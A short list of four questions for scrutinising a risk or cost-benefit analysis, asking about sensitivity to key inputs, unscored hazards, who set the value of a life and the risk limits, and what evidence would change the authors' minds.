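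- Which single input would change the top choice, and is anyone measuring it?
- Where did the hazards without a score end up?
- Who set the value of a life and the limits on risk, and do they gain from the result?
- What evidence would change the authors' minds, and will it arrive before the decision?
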